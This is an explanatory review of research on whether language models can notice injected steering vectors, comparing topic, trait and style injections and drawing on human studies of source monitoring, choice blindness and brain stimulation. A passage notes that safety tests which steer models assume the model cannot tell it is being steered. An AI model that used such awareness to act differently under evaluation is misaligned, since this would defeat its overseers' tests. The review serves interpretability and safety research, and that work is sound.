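# Which internal interventions a language model can recognize as not its own

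## Changing a model's internal state and asking whether it noticed

A language model turns text into numbers, computes with them layer by layer, and turns the result back into text. Researchers who run the model can change those numbers partway through and then ask the model whether it noticed anything. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with a short conversation at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The user tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its neural network and will do so on half of the trials. The user later begins Trial 1 by asking whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. On an injection trial, the researcher adds a pattern of numbers that stands for a word, such as "bread", starting just before "Trial 1" and continuing until the reply ends. On a control trial,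 the researcher adds nothing. The text is the same in both cases and never mentions bread, so if the model reliably names bread only on injection trials, its answer must depend on what happened inside it.

Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected word on about a fifth of such trials. These trials did not test whether it would notice a push toward flattery, risk-taking or a formal tone. A common guess is that it would have noticed nothing and treated the result as its own.

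### Activations, layers and the residual stream

The model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes each one through a stack of layers. Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight Google model used in many of these experiments, has 62 layers. The numbers the model computes along the way are called activations. At each token position, a list of numbers called the residual stream runs through all the layers. Each layer reads it, computes something, and adds the result back in. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) defines the residual stream as the sum of the outputs of all earlier components. According to *Talking Heads*, a study of two small models, layers communicate by writing features into narrow parts of the stream, which later layers read.

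An intervention is hard for a model to notice because the experimenter adds a vector to the residual stream, just as the model's own layers add their outputs. The next layer receives only the total, with nothing to mark which part came from earlier layers and which from the experimenter. A model that notices the change has to infer it from something else, such as a poor fit between the total and the text it has just read.

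A base model has been trained only to predict how a text continues. Post-training turns it into an assistant that answers questions, declines some requests and speaks of itself as "I". Base models do badly at these tests.

### How researchers make a steering vector

A steering vector is a direction in the space of activations that researchers add to the residual stream, or remove from it, to change what the model says or does. To get one for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded the activations at the last token before the reply. The same recording for 100 unrelated words, among them desks, honey and glaciers, gave an average to subtract:

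v(bread) = h(bread) − average of h(w) over the 100 baseline words

The subtraction removes what all such requests have in common and leaves roughly what is particular to bread. Adding this vector while asking the model about its internal state is called concept injection. *Latent Introspection* (2026) computes the vector differently, using pairs of prompts in which one asks the model to talk about the concept and the other asks it to talk about anything. It then takes the principal component, the main direction of variation among the paired activations.

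A trait needs a different contrast, because the researcher wants the model to show the trait and not to discuss it. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated pipeline that writes prompts to draw out opposite behaviors, such as evil and non-evil answers, and then subtracts:

v(trait) = average h over answers that show the trait − average h over answers that do not

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) did this for 240 traits. The researchers generated 2,400 answers per trait on each side, had a judge score how strongly the answers showed the trait, and averaged the activations over all answer tokens. This method works only if the model will display the trait. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), the standard procedure failed for some traits, and the researchers had to use a vector from a related fine-tuned model.

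A word vector usually comes from a single token at the end of a question, while a trait vector usually comes from an average over whole answers. If a model detects a word vector but not a trait vector, the reason could be how the vectors were made rather than what they represent.

The vectors also contain more than the intended concept. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* that a plain difference of averages picks up any topic, style or answer length that differs between the two sets. To test this, they built training sets in which about 90% of the examples came from one cluster of topics. The vector for the intended concept then had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the direction of that topic, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. An evaluator who injects a "flattery" vector made from answers about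 cooking may therefore also inject a large cooking component.

### How hard to push

Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, who tested models that take images as well as text, write the injection as

h′ = h + a·|h|·v

where h is the activation at one token and one layer, |h| is its length (its norm), v is the steering vector scaled to length 1, and a is the injection strength. Take an activation of length 100 and a = 0.2. The researcher adds an arrow of length 20. Suppose it stands at right angles to h, which is nearly true of unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. The new length is √(100² + 20²), or about 102, and the activation has turned by arctan(0.2), about 11 degrees. The push changes the direction far more than the length.

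Other experiments, including Lindsey's, multiply the raw vector by a fixed number such as 2 or 4. These multipliers are hard to compare across layers because vector lengths can vary widely. In Gemma-3-27B, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that raw concept vectors grow about twentyfold in length between layers 21 and 41. Stating strength as a share of the activation's norm accounts for this, but equal shares need not have equal effects on behavior. The setting that worked best in their tests was a = 0.2 for Gemma-3-27B and a = 1.3 for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, where the added vector is longer than the activation itself. The useful range within Gemma-3-27B was narrow. The model mostly missed injections at 0.1, and at 0.4 and above its replies could lose the format the prompt asked for. A flattery vector and a bread vector at the same a may therefore differ considerably in their effects, and a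 model could miss the flattery only because its effect was weaker.

### Topics, traits and styles

Steering vectors fall into three rough classes. A topical vector stands for a subject, such as bread or oceans. A dispositional vector stands for a trait, a preference or a tendency to act, such as flattery or risk-taking. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) measured such tendencies by how many dollars the steered model shared in the Dictator Game, in which one player divides a sum of money, and by whether it cooperated or defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A stylistic vector stands for a manner of expression, such as formality or capital letters. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk et al., 2026) describes style as how something is said rather than what is said.

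A vector's class depends on the contrast used to make it, whatever its label. Lindsey's word lists include "courage" and "loyalty". A vector made from "Tell me about courage" represents courage as a topic, and there is no particular reason to expect it to make the model braver. A vector made from bold answers minus timid ones would be dispositional, though a researcher might well give both vectors the same name.

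These categories still overlap. Anthropic's work treats politeness as a character trait, while Diallo and colleagues list it as a style, alongside emotion and persona. "All caps" is even harder to classify, because it is a style of writing that also has a familiar name and meaning. Lindsey made that vector by contrasting a prompt in capital letters with a control prompt, and Claude Opus 4.1 noticed it and described it as something to do with loudness or shouting.

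Stolfo and colleagues projected vectors for formatting instructions onto the model's vocabulary to see which tokens each one promotes. This gives some indication of how easily a style vector could be named. The lowercase vector promoted "lower" and "lowest", which describe the style. The vector for answering in Urdu promoted "Pakistan" and "Islam", which are topics. The vector for capital letters promoted "PRO", "FOR" and "AND", which are just text in capitals. If models do detect some style vectors, it may be because those vectors also promote a topic, and a fair test would have to check for this first.

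### Noticing, attributing and disowning

"Recognizing a change as not its own" can mean at least three things, and experiments often run them together.

The weakest form of recognition is noticing an anomaly, where the model reports that something about its present state is unusual. Attributing the anomaly to an outside cause is a further step. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that Lindsey's design cannot separate the two. It contains only injected and untouched trials, so "my state is unusual" and "someone altered my activations" are true on exactly the same trials. They added a control in which text alone pushes the model toward a concept, without any change to its activations, and four open-weight models often reported an injection there too. They also argue that a crude rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of the activation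 passes a threshold could be accurate without monitoring anything in a richer sense.

Source attribution is a model's statement of whether some content came from its own processing, the input, or an experimenter. A model can identify the content correctly but attribute it to the wrong source. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues injected concepts into Gemma-3-27B and asked it separately what it saw, whether anyone had injected a thought, and what the thought was. Shown a blank gray image, the model listed the injected concept as a visible object in 22.7% of trials.

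Disowning an output differs from flagging an injection because it concerns words already written. Lindsey asked a model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, then inserted an unrelated word, "bread", into its reply as a prefill, which is text that someone else writes in the model's turn. When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the bread vector before the prefill, the model tended to accept the word as intended and made up a reason for it, even though a model can flag this kind of injection in another experiment. The effect on flagging was strongest about two-thirds of the way through the layers, and the effect on disowning was strongest slightly over halfway, which suggests separate mechanisms. For a trait, disowning may be the more informative test. For example, a steered model that has just flattered a user can be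 asked whether it meant what it said.

### Detection and identification

Detection is the model's report that something was changed, and identification is its correct naming of what was added. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a study of how open-weight models do both, treats detection as the harder and more interesting part. Adding a vector for "bread" in a late layer makes the word "bread" more likely whether or not the model detects the change, so a model that must name something tends to name it. To measure identification by itself, the researchers prefilled the reply with a claim to have detected a thought and let the model finish the sentence.

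A model can report that a concept was injected without correctly naming the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large open models. When the Qwen model reported an injection but named a specific wrong concept, it named "apple" 75% of the time.

Lindsey's one-in-five figure counts only trials in which the model both detected the change and correctly identified it. This scoring favors topics over traits. A bread vector makes the model more likely to say "bread", which is the correct answer, while a flattery vector makes it more likely to give compliments but may not make it more likely to say "flattery". Traits could therefore score near zero even if models detected them as often as topics.

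### Hits, false alarms and d′

Detection rates alone mean little, since a model that always answers "yes" detects everything. A hit is a report of an intervention on a trial that had one, and a false alarm is such a report when none took place. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. A d′ of 0 means the model cannot tell the two kinds of trial apart.

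*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports, for example, that Gemma-3-27B had a hit rate of 63.8% and a false-alarm rate of 7.3% after the researchers removed the direction that drives refusals. That gives d′ = 0.35 − (−1.45), or about 1.8. The base version had hit rates of roughly 40% and a false-alarm rate of 42.3%, so its d′ is about 0.

Many of these experiments report no false alarms, so the formula can't give a finite d′, because z(0) is minus infinity. The usual fix is to count half a false alarm instead of none. Before the researchers removed the refusal direction, Gemma-3-27B had 10.8% hits and no false alarms. With this fix, its d′ would be about 1.3 if there were 100 control trials, which is below 1.8, and about 2.1 if there were 1,000, which is above it. The jump in hits from 10.8% to 63.8% therefore doesn't show whether the model became better at telling the trials apart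 or just more willing to say yes.

The d′ measure also misses some biases. The injection itself can make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, and control trials without an injection will not reveal this. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found this problem in small models, where stronger injections increased the general tendency to say yes but did not change sensitivity to the introspective question. Researchers can check for this by asking unrelated questions during the injection whose answer is plainly no. Lindsey did this with word vectors and found no increase in "yes" answers. A vector for flattery or agreeableness seems much more likely to cause one.

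### The hypothesis

These terms make the common guess testable. If it is right, then for pushes with comparable effects on behavior, d′ should be clearly above zero for topical vectors and close to zero for dispositional and stylistic ones. In the latter cases, a model asked about a steered answer should present the trait or style as its own. The guess is superficially plausible because bread is out of place in a conversation about neural networks, whereas almost any reply can be a little warmer or more cautious.

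The answer matters to safety researchers, who steer models toward or away from traits to test them. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) note in *Steering Awareness* that this work assumes, usually without saying so, that the model cannot tell it is being steered. The experiments with bread and similar words are relevant to that assumption only if their results carry over to traits. Lindsey left this open, listing "representations of behavioral propensities, or preferences" among the things future experiments might inject.

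One result already counts against a clean split. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* looked for the main directions among the word vectors that Gemma-3-27B detected well. One ran from casual to formal, and pushing the model either way along it could make the model report an injected thought. But the paper extracted this direction from vectors for words, not from formal and casual answers, so it may carry more information about topic than its label suggests.

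## How people tell their own thoughts and feelings from outside influence

People face much the same problem as a model that has to tell an injected vector from its own processing. In 1981 the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye asked how people tell memories of real events from memories of things they only imagined, a skill they called reality monitoring. In 1993 Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay extended their answer to sources of every kind, in what is known as the source-monitoring framework. Johnson and Mitchell explain in the encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* that a mental experience typically carries no tag specifying its origin. People infer it from what the experience contains and from their beliefs about what experiences of each kind are usually like.

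### Cues in place of labels

Memories of perceived events tend to contain more sensory detail and more information about place and time, while memories of imagined events tend to contain more traces of mental effort, such as the work of building up an image. Some dreams are more vivid than some waking events, so a person can weigh these cues normally and still get the source wrong. Most of these judgments are quick, but people reason more slowly when a mistake would have serious consequences. Johnson and Mitchell give the example of someone who vividly remembers Frank talking at a party and then recalls that Frank was out of town that day.

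Experimenters can mislead people about where a memory came from by changing the cues. *Monitoring what is real* (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017) describes a study in which people heard a speaker say some words and imagined others. They were more likely to claim later that they had heard an imagined word if they had imagined it in the speaker's voice rather than their own. People also judge sources by plausibility. In an example from *Source memory for advertisements*, people credit a left-wing newspaper with a statement because it matches the newspaper's politics.

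In their own experiment, Garrison and colleagues gave 45 people familiar word pairs such as "Bacon and Eggs". Sometimes the second word was missing and the participant had to supply it. Participants said each pair aloud or silently to themselves, and later judged whether the second word had been presented, imagined or neither. They judged the source more accurately after speaking than after silent speech, and less accurately for pairs they had heard than for pairs they had seen. The researchers had expected the difference between hearing and seeing, because saying a word silently is more like hearing it than like reading it. (Researchers have since given similar tests to models that take images as well as text.)

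People more often mistook words they had produced for words presented to them than the reverse, and earlier studies had found the same bias. One explanation is that people expect to remember the effort of producing something, so when they don't, they conclude that it came from outside. Psychologists call this the "it had to be you" effect. If models worked the same way, they would tend to attribute too much to outside influence, which is the opposite of the common guess about traits.

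### Claiming other people's ideas

Alan Brown and Dana Murphy (1989) studied cryptomnesia, or unconscious plagiarism, in which people mistake someone else's idea for their own. Groups of four took turns naming sports, musical instruments, clothes and four-legged animals until each person had given four examples in each category. Everyone then tried to write down their own sixteen examples. According to Southern Methodist University's blog, 75% of participants listed at least one item that another member of their group had offered.

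That figure includes anyone who made even one slip in sixteen answers, so the share of wrong answers could have been as low as about 5%. Brown and Murphy also required people to fill every space. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, point out that people who had run out of their own answers may have written down ones they knew to be someone else's.

*Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall* (Perfect and Stark, 2012) tested how often people claim others' ideas as their own when they can leave blanks and are told not to guess. Groups of four invented new uses for a brick, a shoe, a paper clip and a button. Each participant then imagined some of the group's ideas, wrote three improvements to others, and left the rest alone. A week later, 27 people tried to recall their own ideas. On average, they wrongly claimed 0.26 of the 12 ideas by other people that they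 had left alone (about 2%) and 0.50 of the 12 they had imagined (about 4%). They had made two kinds of improvement, each to 12 ideas by other people, and they claimed about 1.4 of the 12 ideas (about 11%) for each kind.

The effect was the same whether people improved an idea for their own use or for an older adult's, so personal relevance does not explain it. Perfect and Stark favor an explanation from the source-monitoring framework: improving an idea takes the same kind of mental work as inventing one, and people later take the traces of that work as a sign that the idea was theirs. People may therefore find it harder to recognize an outside influence as not their own once they have built on it.

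Most of these studies asked people to recall only their own ideas, so they could detect only one kind of error, claiming a partner's idea as one's own. When Hollins and colleagues also asked participants to recall their partner's ideas, they credited their own ideas to their partner more often than they claimed their partner's. Memory for ideas therefore does not show a general bias toward claiming them as one's own.

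### Moods and their causes

The common guess about models mainly concerns traits and styles, and the closest human comparison may be a mood. A mood affects many judgments at once and often has no obvious source. In *Mood as Information*, Schwarz and Clore (2003) revisit two experiments they published twenty years earlier. They proposed that people judge something partly by asking themselves how they feel about it, and can mistake a feeling with some other cause for a reaction to the thing they are judging.

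In the laboratory experiment, students sat in a small, dark, soundproofed room. Some heard that earlier visitors had felt tense and depressed there, others heard that the room made people elated, and a control group heard nothing about it. The students then described a happy or sad event from their lives in detail and rated their satisfaction with life. Recalling a sad event lowered their ratings less if they could blame the room for their mood, and more if they believed the room should have cheered them up. What they had heard about the room made no such difference when they recalled a happy event.

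In the second experiment, an interviewer telephoned students on sunny or rainy days, pretended to be calling from out of town, and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. Students were more satisfied on sunny days. But when the interviewer first asked, "By the way, how's the weather down there?", the difference disappeared. The question changed students' answers only on rainy days, when they seem to have attributed their low mood to the rain and stopped treating it as a sign of how their lives were going. *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983) reports samples of 61 and 84 people. The weather experiment had six conditions (two kinds of weather and three ways of raising or not raising the subject), with about 14 people in each.

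The weather result has not held up well. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, calculates that the original difference was 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, larger than the gap of about 1.5 points between people who married in the past year and people who were widowed. He cites a study of a million Americans that found no effect of weather on life satisfaction, even on unseasonable days, and describes the effect in 90,000 Australian survey responses as basically zero. Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2016), who analyzed the Australian data in *Subjective wellbeing*, report "robust evidence" that daily weather affects life satisfaction. Both can be right, because a sample that large can reveal an effect too small to matter.

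These surveys did not measure mood or draw anyone's attention to the weather, so they did not test misattribution itself. Simonsohn acknowledges this and does not take the failures to refute the theory. But laboratory results are also weak. Yap and colleagues (2017) ran nine experiments on induced mood and life satisfaction and found mostly small and inconsistent effects. *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* found that induced moods changed people's answers about their work, health and personality little or not at all. The idea that people misread moods remains plausible, but these experiments provide little evidence of how often it happens.

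Schwarz and Clore also distinguish moods from emotions, which bears on the comparison between topics and traits. A person is "in" a bad mood but angry "about" something. Because anger has an object, people are less likely to mistake it for a reaction to something else. Once the anger fades into general irritation, people lose track of its source, and the irritation may affect unrelated judgments more.

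### Reasons people give for their choices

People can also be aware of an influence and still not know that it affected them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passersby to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. People chose the rightmost pair over the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

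In another of their experiments, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later named a detergent, among other things. The pairs doubled the frequency of target answers such as "Tide" from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but hardly ever gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the experimenters asked about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably influenced them. But the number who reported an influence bore little relation to the number influenced. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for others the number who did was more than twice the number probably affected.

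Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behavior with general theories about what causes what, and are right when the real cause is plausible. Their best argument is that people without the relevant experience give the same explanations. In one study, readers of a passage from a novel said that a particular description had increased its emotional impact. The description had made no measurable difference, and readers who had not seen it predicted almost exactly the same effect. An explanation that an outsider could also give is weak evidence of introspection, whether it comes from a person or from a language model explaining its own state.

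Critics think the conclusion goes too far. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stockings study tested whether people knew the causes of their decision, not whether they could observe themselves deciding. Someone who says "this pair felt softer" may be describing a real impression without knowing that the pair's position produced it. Morris and colleagues (2023) found that people can report fairly accurately how much weight they gave to different features when choosing between options. The classic studies show that self-explanation can fail badly, but the experimenters had picked situations where they expected it to fail.

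In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at once on 46 of 354 such trials (13%). Counting those who said afterward that they had noticed something, participants detected at most 26% of the swaps. They did no better when the two faces looked very different.

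Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence between explanations of real and swapped choices. Some participants cited features that only the swapped-in face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others gave reasons that fit only the face they had originally picked, so some trace of the first choice remained. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterward ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed the swap but were too embarrassed to say so.

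The effect, called choice blindness, extends to attitudes. Hall and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, secretly altered the answers of 162 Swedish voters on a political questionnaire. The voters corrected no more than 22% of the altered answers, and many argued for positions opposite to those they had marked minutes before. These experiments changed the evidence about a choice without acting directly on the brain, so they are closer to prefilling a model's reply than to injecting a vector. In Lindsey's prefill experiment the model usually disowned an unrelated word such as "bread", whereas people usually accepted the wrong face, which was at least a possible choice because it came from the same pair.

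### The feeling of having willed an act

In *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley proposed that people feel they willed an act when a thought about the act comes shortly before it (priority), the thought matches the act (consistency), and the act has no other obvious cause (exclusivity). On this view the feeling of will is an inference, and people can feel they willed an act they didn't cause or fail to feel they willed one they did.

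In a test of the role of timing, a participant and a confederate moved a computer mouse together over a screen full of small pictures. On some trials the confederate secretly forced the cursor to stop on a particular object, such as a swan. The participant heard the word "swan" through headphones before or after the stop, and then rated how much they had intended it. Ratings were higher when the word came one or five seconds before the stop than when it came thirty seconds before or one second after. But the average rating for forced stops was close to the middle of the scale, so participants felt only partly responsible for the shared movement.

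The three conditions offer a simple way to interpret the two kinds of intervention on models. An injected concept such as "bread" violates consistency because nothing in the conversation leads up to it. A push toward warmth can satisfy all three conditions, because the user's message gives a reason for warmth and no other cause is visible. But the model in Lindsey's experiment is told that a researcher may be injecting thoughts, which weakens exclusivity for both kinds of intervention.

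The comparator account instead locates the difference between self and other at a lower level, in the control of movement. When the brain sends a command to a muscle, it also uses a copy of the command to predict what the movement will feel like. The movement feels self-produced if the sensation matches the prediction and foreign if it doesn't. This helps explain why people can't easily tickle themselves. Sarah-Jayne Blakemore, Chris Frith and Daniel Wolpert (1999) had people stroke their own palms through a robot, and the touch felt more ticklish when the robot delayed it by a fraction of a second.

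Researchers have tried to extend the comparator account to thought. A person whose brain failed to predict their own inner speech might hear it as someone else's voice, as in some hallucinations. But Garrison and colleagues report doubts that thinking has the same physiological consequences as moving, and note that there is no direct evidence of a comparator for auditory processing. Matthis Synofzik, Gottfried Vosgerau and Albert Newen raise a broader objection in *Beyond the Comparator Model* (2008). They separate a basic feeling of agency from an explicit judgment about who acted, and argue that the judgment also draws on beliefs and context.

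Movement cues can outweigh the content of a choice. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people rejected outcomes they had wanted, with great confidence, if they had reached them through the wrong action. Taken with choice blindness, this suggests that people monitor some aspects of an act closely and others hardly at all. It is an open question whether a language model has anything like a comparator. To have one, the model would need some expectation of its own state to compare with its actual state.

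### Direct stimulation of the brain

In all the experiments so far, the influence reached people through their senses. Neurosurgeons can bypass the senses, which makes brain stimulation the closest human parallel to adding a vector to a model's activations. The evidence is limited because most reports concern one patient or a handful, all with a neurological or psychiatric illness, and the patients usually know that they have electrodes in their brains.

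Wilder Penfield, a neurosurgeon in Montreal, operated on epilepsy patients while they were awake. In *The Mystery of the Mind* (1975), he recalls that when he made a patient's hand move by stimulating the motor cortex, the patient would invariably say something like "I didn't do that. You did." Penfield was summarizing many operations from memory and gave no rates, but the reaction he describes is a clear case of people disowning a movement.

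Stimulation of the temporal lobe sometimes produced something more like an injected topic. Penfield and Perot (1963) reported that it made 40 of 520 patients hear voices or music, or see scenes. These patients generally remained aware that they were in an operating room. One woman heard an orchestra each time Penfield stimulated a certain point, and believed that someone was turning on a gramophone. She knew that the music was not her own thought but attributed it to the wrong outside source. Gemma-3-27B made a similar error when it listed an injected concept as an object in a blank gray image.

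In *Physical Control of the Mind* (1969), José Delgado described a patient who turned his head and body slowly from side to side, as if looking for something, when stimulated deep in the front of the brain. Delgado repeated the stimulation six times over two days. Each time the patient treated the movement as his own and explained it, for example by saying that he was looking for his slippers or had heard a noise. This is a single case, and Delgado saw two possible explanations. The patient may have invented a reason for a movement he had not intended, or the current may have caused a hallucination or an urge that he then truthfully reported.

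*Electric Current Stimulates Laughter*, by Itzhak Fried and colleagues (1998), describes another single case, a 16-year-old girl with epilepsy. Stimulating a small area of her left frontal lobe made her smile at low currents and laugh at higher ones. The current also made her feel amused, but she attributed her amusement to whatever was in front of her. When she was looking at a picture of a horse, she said the horse was funny. At another point she said the doctors were "just so funny" standing around.

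In *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans* (2009), Michel Desmurget and colleagues stimulated two brain areas with electric current in seven patients undergoing brain surgery. Stimulating the parietal cortex gave patients a desire to move a hand or foot, or to speak, and they described this as something they wanted to do. At higher currents they believed they had moved, although recordings showed no muscle activity. Stimulating the premotor cortex made patients move their mouths or limbs, but they firmly denied having moved. The feeling of having moved therefore depended on which area was stimulated, and it could occur without movement or be absent during it. The exact locations are less certain than this finding, because the study had few patients and current can spread to connected areas.

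Deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes permanently, has changed some patients' moods and tastes. Boulos-Paul Bejjani and colleagues (1999) reported on a 65-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease and no history of depression. Within seconds of stimulation through one electrode contact, she began to cry and said that she was fed up with life and that everything was useless. She talked about her life as hopeless and did not describe a sadness that had come from nowhere. The feeling went away less than two minutes after the doctors switched off the current.

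Mariska Mantione, Martijn Figee and Damiaan Denys (2014) described a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder who had never cared much about music. Some months after surgery to implant a brain stimulator, he heard Johnny Cash on the radio, was deeply moved, and began listening only to Cash. When the stimulator's battery ran down, he went back to his old favorites. This is a single case, and a new enthusiasm can have other causes. But it is the only one of these reports in which the change was a lasting preference, which is what a dispositional vector is meant to produce.

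### What the human findings predict

These findings broadly fit the common guess about models. People tend to disown specific content that doesn't fit the situation, such as an orchestra in an operating room, but they tend to accept a general shift in feeling as their own when something nearby could plausibly explain it, as the girl did when she said the horse was funny. If models resemble people in this respect, a model should report an injected "bread" as foreign and attribute injected warmth to the user's message. It should also be more likely to disown the warmth after a warning that someone may have altered its tone, just as students discounted a low mood once they had thought about the rain. That last prediction deserves less confidence, given the replication record.

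The prediction depends on how plausible the injected content is in context, as well as on its type. A model talking about breakfast might miss an injected thought of bread, because the conversation would explain it. Flattery injected while the model is writing a legal contract might be easy to notice, since nothing in the contract would explain it. An experiment that always injects topics into unrelated conversations and traits into suitable ones couldn't separate the effect of plausibility from the effect of content type.

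Desmurget's patients accepted an evoked intention as their own but disowned an evoked movement, although both were specific. This suggests a different explanation, that ownership may depend on whether the current acts before or after the brain forms an intention. The corresponding factor in a model would be the layer and token position of the injection. Lindsey's prefill result is consistent with this, since the model accepted "bread" as intended when the vector was present before the word appeared.

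Several findings count against the prediction more directly. In choice blindness, people accept a specific outcome that contradicts their own choice, and Delgado's patient accepted specific movements. People also make the opposite error. Those with schizophrenia sometimes experience their own thoughts as inserted by someone else, and healthy people credit their own ideas to others more often than they claim other people's ideas. People also sometimes notice general changes. Michael Schüpbach and colleagues (2006) interviewed 29 Parkinson's patients after deep brain stimulation, and some said that they no longer recognized themselves. Josef Parvizi and colleagues (2013) stimulated the cingulate cortex of two epilepsy patients. Both reported a sudden sense of facing a challenge and being determined to get through it, but nothing of the kind when the researchers only pretended to switch on the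 current. That state was about as dispositional as any in this literature, and the patients may have noticed it because it started abruptly. A model would have no such change to notice if a steering vector were already active when the conversation began.

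## Experiments that inject a topic and ask for a report

In the prompt Lindsey used for *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the user claims to be an interpretability researcher, someone who studies what happens inside neural networks, and explains the injections to Claude before the first trial. Claude's reply to this explanation is a scripted "Ok." Patients with electrodes in their brains usually have a similar warning that a doctor may switch on the current.

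### How Lindsey ran the test

The injection begins at the blank line before "Trial 1", so the vector alters the model's activations while it processes the question and its own answer, but not while it processes the explanation.

Lindsey made a vector for each of 50 randomly selected words, including dust, origami and secrecy. He injected the vectors at strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 and at layers spaced roughly evenly through the model, with 50 trials for each combination. He always injected a vector at the layer where he had recorded it, so the experiment can't show whether a layer does well because it represents words clearly or because later layers can make good use of a change there.

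Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. To pass, a reply had to be coherent, claim that there was an injected thought, and name the right word or something closely related. The claim also had to come before the word or together with it. If the right word was "bread", for example, "I think I detect an injected thought about bread" would pass, but a reply that said "bread" first and then called it the injected thought would fail.

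The order matters because steering makes a model talk about the concept. Once the model has written "bread", it can see that the word is out of place and conclude that someone interfered, as an outside reader could. A model that reports the injection before writing the word can't have relied on that clue.

### How often Claude succeeded

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at its best setting, which was an injection about two-thirds of the way through the model at a strength of 2. A strength of 4 worked about as well. With 50 trials per setting, that is about 10 successes, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 11% to 33%. Lindsey also picked the best of many settings, which tends to inflate the rate. With injections at later layers, the model sometimes mentioned the word without recognizing it as an injected thought, or recognized it only after saying it.

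The production models, the versions Anthropic releases, raised no false alarms in 100 control trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Lindsey also tested unreleased "helpful-only" variants, which Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests, and some of them raised many false alarms. In its false alarms, the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4 most often named "apple" and "elephant".

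To check for a general tendency to say yes, Lindsey asked the model 20 questions whose answer was no, such as whether penguins live at the North Pole and whether it was human, and found no such tendency. At high injection strengths the replies became incoherent, but not at the strength of 2 used in the main test.

Lindsey also considered that a model inclined to talk about bread might claim to detect an injected thought because the claim lets it mention bread. He therefore changed the question so that a model that detected nothing could still talk about any concept. Claude Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials, so this explanation does not seem to account for much.

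The warning made a large difference. When Lindsey dropped it and asked only, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", the injection raised the rate of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 replies suggested the model was aware of the injected concept. Researchers who steer a model in a safety test do not normally warn it first, so this weaker result may better reflect what happens in those tests.

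Lindsey ran these tests before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so his results do not show whether newer Claude models do better. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models and calls the results "fairly messy". Injection requires access to a model's activations, and Shiller notes that researchers outside the leading companies cannot directly test the models most likely to have the ability. He argues that the companies' own researchers should show that their models are different.

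### Which vectors Claude noticed

Lindsey compared five categories of words: famous people, countries, concrete nouns, abstract nouns and verbs. He made 50 vectors for each category and injected them into Claude Opus 4.1 at the layer where it performed best, with a strength of 2. The model did best on abstract nouns such as "justice", "betrayal" and "tradition", but had some success in every category. Lindsey's impression was that it noticed abstract concepts with some emotional charge especially easily.

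The abstract nouns included words for dispositions, such as "loyalty", "courage", "trust" and "cooperation", but their vectors represent topics, so the model's success with them doesn't show that it would notice a change in its own character. The score also required the model to name the injected word correctly, so abstract nouns may have scored best only because they were easier to name.

Lindsey also injected random vectors, which had no intended meaning. These had to be much larger than the word vectors before the model noticed any of them. When they were as long as a word vector injected at strength 8, four times the strength used in the main test, the model reported an injection on 9 of 100 trials. This counts against the idea that the model responds only to the size of the change, because random vectors should then have been reported at least as often as word vectors a quarter of their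 length.

Lindsey also reversed the word vectors, so that injecting the bread vector, for example, pushed activations away from bread. At strength 4, the reversed vectors worked about as well as ordinary ones. Bread has no obvious opposite, and the names the model gave, such as "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", followed no visible pattern. He suspects that the model made them up, although it may still have detected a change. The model may therefore be able to notice a vector that has no nameable meaning, which matters for traits because they can be hard to name.

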